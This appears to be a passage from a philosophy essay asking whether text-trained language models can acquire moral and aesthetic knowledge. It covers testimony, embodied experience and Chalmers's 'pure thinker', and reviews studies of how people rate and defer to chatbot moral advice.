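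The first stage of training resembles learning from evidence, but some later uses of a model are similar to accepting testimony. For example, if a user gives a finished model a witness's report and asks what happened, and the model answers as though the report were true, it is doing something very like taking the witness's word.

### Does evidence avoid the limit?

Even if testimony cannot give knowledge of beauty, a model might gain it by treating people's verdicts as evidence, depending on why testimony fails. On Hopkins's earlier view, a verdict on beauty can still serve as evidence, so a model could learn from a critic with a good record. But the acquaintance principle normally rules out inference as well as testimony. Also, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hearer who considers a speaker's track record may still count as deferring to her.

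A person can watch the films a friend recommends and judge whether the friend was right, but a model that learns only to predict text learns what people tend to say, with no separate information about who is right. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. In mathematics, developers can correct for this by rewarding answers that a computer has checked. But as McGrath argued, nobody can check answers to hard moral questions without doing more moral reasoning.

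An ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early program for giving advice in medical ethics, on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored each possible response on four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and marked the response she thought right. The program then found a rule that fitted all her judgements and applied it to new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of one. A language model can learn from millions of people who disagree, because it can predict what each of them would say. But if its developers want it to give a single answer, they have to decide whose judgement it should follow. The need to choose raises a serious doubt about the model's reliability, but it gives no reason to think that moral knowledge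 could never reach a model through text.

### Norms for a system without tastes

Perhaps the limit applies only to using or asserting a second-hand verdict. A friend who says "The seafood in Sardinia is delicious" implies that she has eaten it. If a chatbot produces the same sentence, readers who know that it has never eaten anything will probably take the sentence as a summary of other people's opinions. The sentence misleads only readers who don't know, or forget, that a chatbot wrote it.

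Ninan's theory is stricter. A system that has tasted nothing has an empty record of likes and dislikes, so it could properly produce "either the tart is delicious or it isn't" but never "the tart is delicious". Any more informative remark would have to be about someone else's tastes, like the cat owner's remark about cat food.

In *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance*, John Collins attributes the peculiarities of aesthetic assertion to a special norm, based on a reading of Kant, and not to the meaning of aesthetic words. If he is right, "the film is beautiful" can mean the same thing whether a critic or a chatbot produces it. But Kant bases judgements of beauty on the judge's own pleasure, so a system that feels no pleasure could never satisfy such a norm. Either it would break the norm every time it called something beautiful, or the norm wouldn't apply to it.

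Nguyen's comparison with games supports the second answer, because the rule against deferring applies only to those who take part in the activity. A car that drives along a marathon route is not cheating unless somebody enters it in the race. Likewise, a student who submits a chatbot's opinion of a painting as her own has broken the norm, but the chatbot has not.

### Learning from reasons

Eleanor's friend gave her a verdict without reasons, but models learn from text that is full of reasons, including philosophy books, court judgments and online arguments. People can exercise all the abilities on Hills's list in writing, so her account of moral understanding doesn't rule out a model acquiring them from text.

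The evidence that models have these abilities is mixed. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested how well models defended their moral reasoning against critical questions. Their defences were relevant and mostly good, and the models often qualified their positions but seldom retracted them. The paper also cites work by Libert and colleagues in which the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts as agents were coherent. Someone who can argue well for a verdict but cannot keep their verdicts consistent has only some of the abilities Hills requires, though better training might supply the rest.

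*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that good answers to moral questions do not show that a model has the understanding or concern normally behind a person's moral judgement. This is not a strong objection to Hills's account if a model keeps giving good answers and explanations in new cases, because she takes understanding to consist in those abilities. It has more force if Howell is right that the person who defers lacks virtue, or if Belkoniene is right that understanding rests on moral appreciation. A model might be like Urkel, the theorist without moral intuitions. It could learn from novels what a compassionate person notices and says, yet not be moved by anyone's suffering.

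### Inheriting experience through text

Text-only models have no bodies, but the people who wrote their training data did. This suggests an argument that models inherit knowledge of embodied experience through human writing:

1. People write about pain, hunger and colour from experience.
2. Their writing preserves the structure of these experiences, such as which pains are alike and which are worse.
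3. A model that predicts the writing well enough recovers that structure.
4. Anything that has the structure of an experience knows what the experience is like.
5. So a good enough model knows what embodied experiences are like.

Yildirim and Paul's suggestion that people project the world into text supports the second and third premises. The second is doubtful for anything that people rarely write down or that they describe wrongly. People seldom mention that polar bears are white, and those who catch balls are mistaken about what their eyes do. Support for the third premise varies with the sensation. Yildirim and Paul were unimpressed by a correlation of only about 0.2 in a 2021 study of colour. They expected larger models to do better, and later ones did, though models' predictions for taste and smell have remained weaker.

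Arguments that nobody can learn what an experience is like by being told about it challenge the fourth premise. Mary knew how red is related to every other colour and still had something to learn when she saw it. On Cath's account, a model with no experiences has nothing to use as a sample of someone else's pain, so it could have very good bronze-standard knowledge but not silver. Pessimists about beauty and morality would object to a similar step, from knowing which films people admire to judging that a film is beautiful. A norm of use or assertion doesn't challenge any of the premises, because it restricts only what one may do with the knowledge.

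Some critics of language models go further and deny that anything without senses can think. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that a symbol such as "red" has no meaning for a computer unless the computer has some sensory connection with red things. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had senses, bodily feelings or mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise, and he finds none here. Even if people always used sensory images to think about numbers, that would not show that every possible thinker must.

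Chalmers then supposes that the being can also read and write, which puts it in much the same position as a text-only model. By reading that Barack Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it could come to think about Obama, just as people who have never met him do. It could also learn mathematics, science and history. But it would only partly grasp "red" or concepts of bodily action such as walking, because it would depend on other people's fuller understanding of them. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, and philosophers dispute how much conceivability shows about what is possible. His argument still undermines the claim that lacking senses is enough to rule out thought, but it leaves the fourth premise of the inheritance argument as doubtful as before.

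Chalmers suggests that if Mary reasoned perfectly, then before she saw red she might be able to answer every question about it that she could answer afterward. In that case, a written test could not show whether a model knows how red looks, however high the score.

A computer can write out an image file as text, much like the last of the letters about Gentileschi's painting. Chalmers thinks a powerful language model might process such a text about as well as an image. He tentatively favours the view that a text-only model could then have sensory representations or even experiences. If so, the model might be the exceptional reader whom Abell's account allows for. The same method would not work for pain, because nobody can write out a toothache point by point.

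### Taking a model's word

A chatbot becomes a source when someone asks it whether it would be wrong to read a partner's messages. Freiman argues that mainstream theories cannot count its answer as testimony, because a chatbot has no intentions, cannot bear responsibility and cannot betray anyone's trust. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". Someone gains knowledge from AI-testimony when an AI generates a true statement without another person's direct involvement, and the statement comes across much as a human's would. A phone that reads out a brother's text message doesn't qualify, because the testimony is the brother's. The definition requires the statement to be true but not the AI to be reliable, so an AI's lucky guess, comparable to Fred's invented story about Barney, would qualify. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* calls proposals of this kind the "Revisionary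 Stance", because they revise existing concepts to fit AI or invent new ones.

A model might, like the creationist teacher, pass on knowledge that it lacks if its moral advice depends on the judgement of wise people. But a doctor who used MedEthEx could find out which ethicist had trained it, whereas a chatbot user usually does not know whose judgement shaped an answer. Responsibility for bad advice is also less clear. Freiman assigns it to the people and institutions behind the system but leaves open how they should share it.

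Many people nevertheless think highly of the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues. It found that people rated advice from the language model GPT-4o as more moral, thoughtful and correct than that of the expert who wrote The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, warn that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

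To avoid this problem, Meincke and colleagues used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies so that it could match his style. Their 187 participants included business students and a panel of academics and clergy, and none of them knew the source of the advice. Participants rated the two sets of advice about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked the AI's 57 per cent of the time. The expert panel picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but the panel was too small to rule out chance.

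Meincke and colleagues then asked other people whose advice they would rather have, without showing them any, and 72.6 per cent of the answers favoured a human expert. The figure was 53.2 per cent among people who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 46.3 per cent without labels. Part of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may be due to a change in the question, because people who had seen the advice said which piece was more useful, not whom they would rather consult.

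Ratings like these show what people find helpful or convincing, which may not be what is right. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues, in reply to an earlier study, that models seem morally superior because of how their answers are written. People's beliefs about the source matter too. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants could tell human from AI justifications better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time, and they agreed more with the justifications they believed were human, whatever the actual source.

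Landes and colleagues tested whether people who follow a model's moral advice are persuaded by its reasons or simply defer. They used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In the first experiment, participants read the same advice, labelled as coming from either a human philosopher or an AI. They rated the human as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by both. In the second, participants first dealt with a model whose advice was either sensible or inappropriate and rambling. The quality of that advice made no detectable difference to how much the model's later recommendation persuaded them.

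In the third experiment, the recommendation came with good reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma or absurd reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than the summary, while absurd ones pushed people the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also finds that adding a justification makes little difference, and suggests that people are influenced because of the dilemma itself, not because the chatbot argues well. Another possible explanation is that a bare recommendation prompts people to think of reasons for themselves, in which case some of those who changed their minds were not deferring.

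If they were deferring, they may have gained correct beliefs but little understanding. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, fear that relying on machines for moral advice could weaken people's moral skills, as relying on satellite navigation can weaken their sense of direction. They recommend designing AI advisers to ask questions, so that users reach conclusions for themselves. This kind of learning does not require the adviser to know anything. In their example, a researcher's colleague has a running joke with her that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A model's suggestion could help someone in the same way even if the model understood nothing about morality.

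An adviser that only asks questions would not have served Peter well, because he often could not see the sexism for himself. When a mistake would harm someone else, Enoch's argument also supports following the more reliable judge, which could in principle be a machine. But following a machine for this reason requires evidence that it is more reliable on the kind of question at hand, and studies of how useful people find its advice do not provide that evidence.

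Someone who asks a chatbot which film to watch can usually check its verdict easily, by seeing the film, and may disagree. The risk is greater when people repeat the verdict without watching. If a thousand of them post it in reviews, and developers train the next model on those reviews, it will look as if a thousand viewers had independently reached the same opinion. The police inspector could learn more from several witnesses than from one only because each had seen the attacker.
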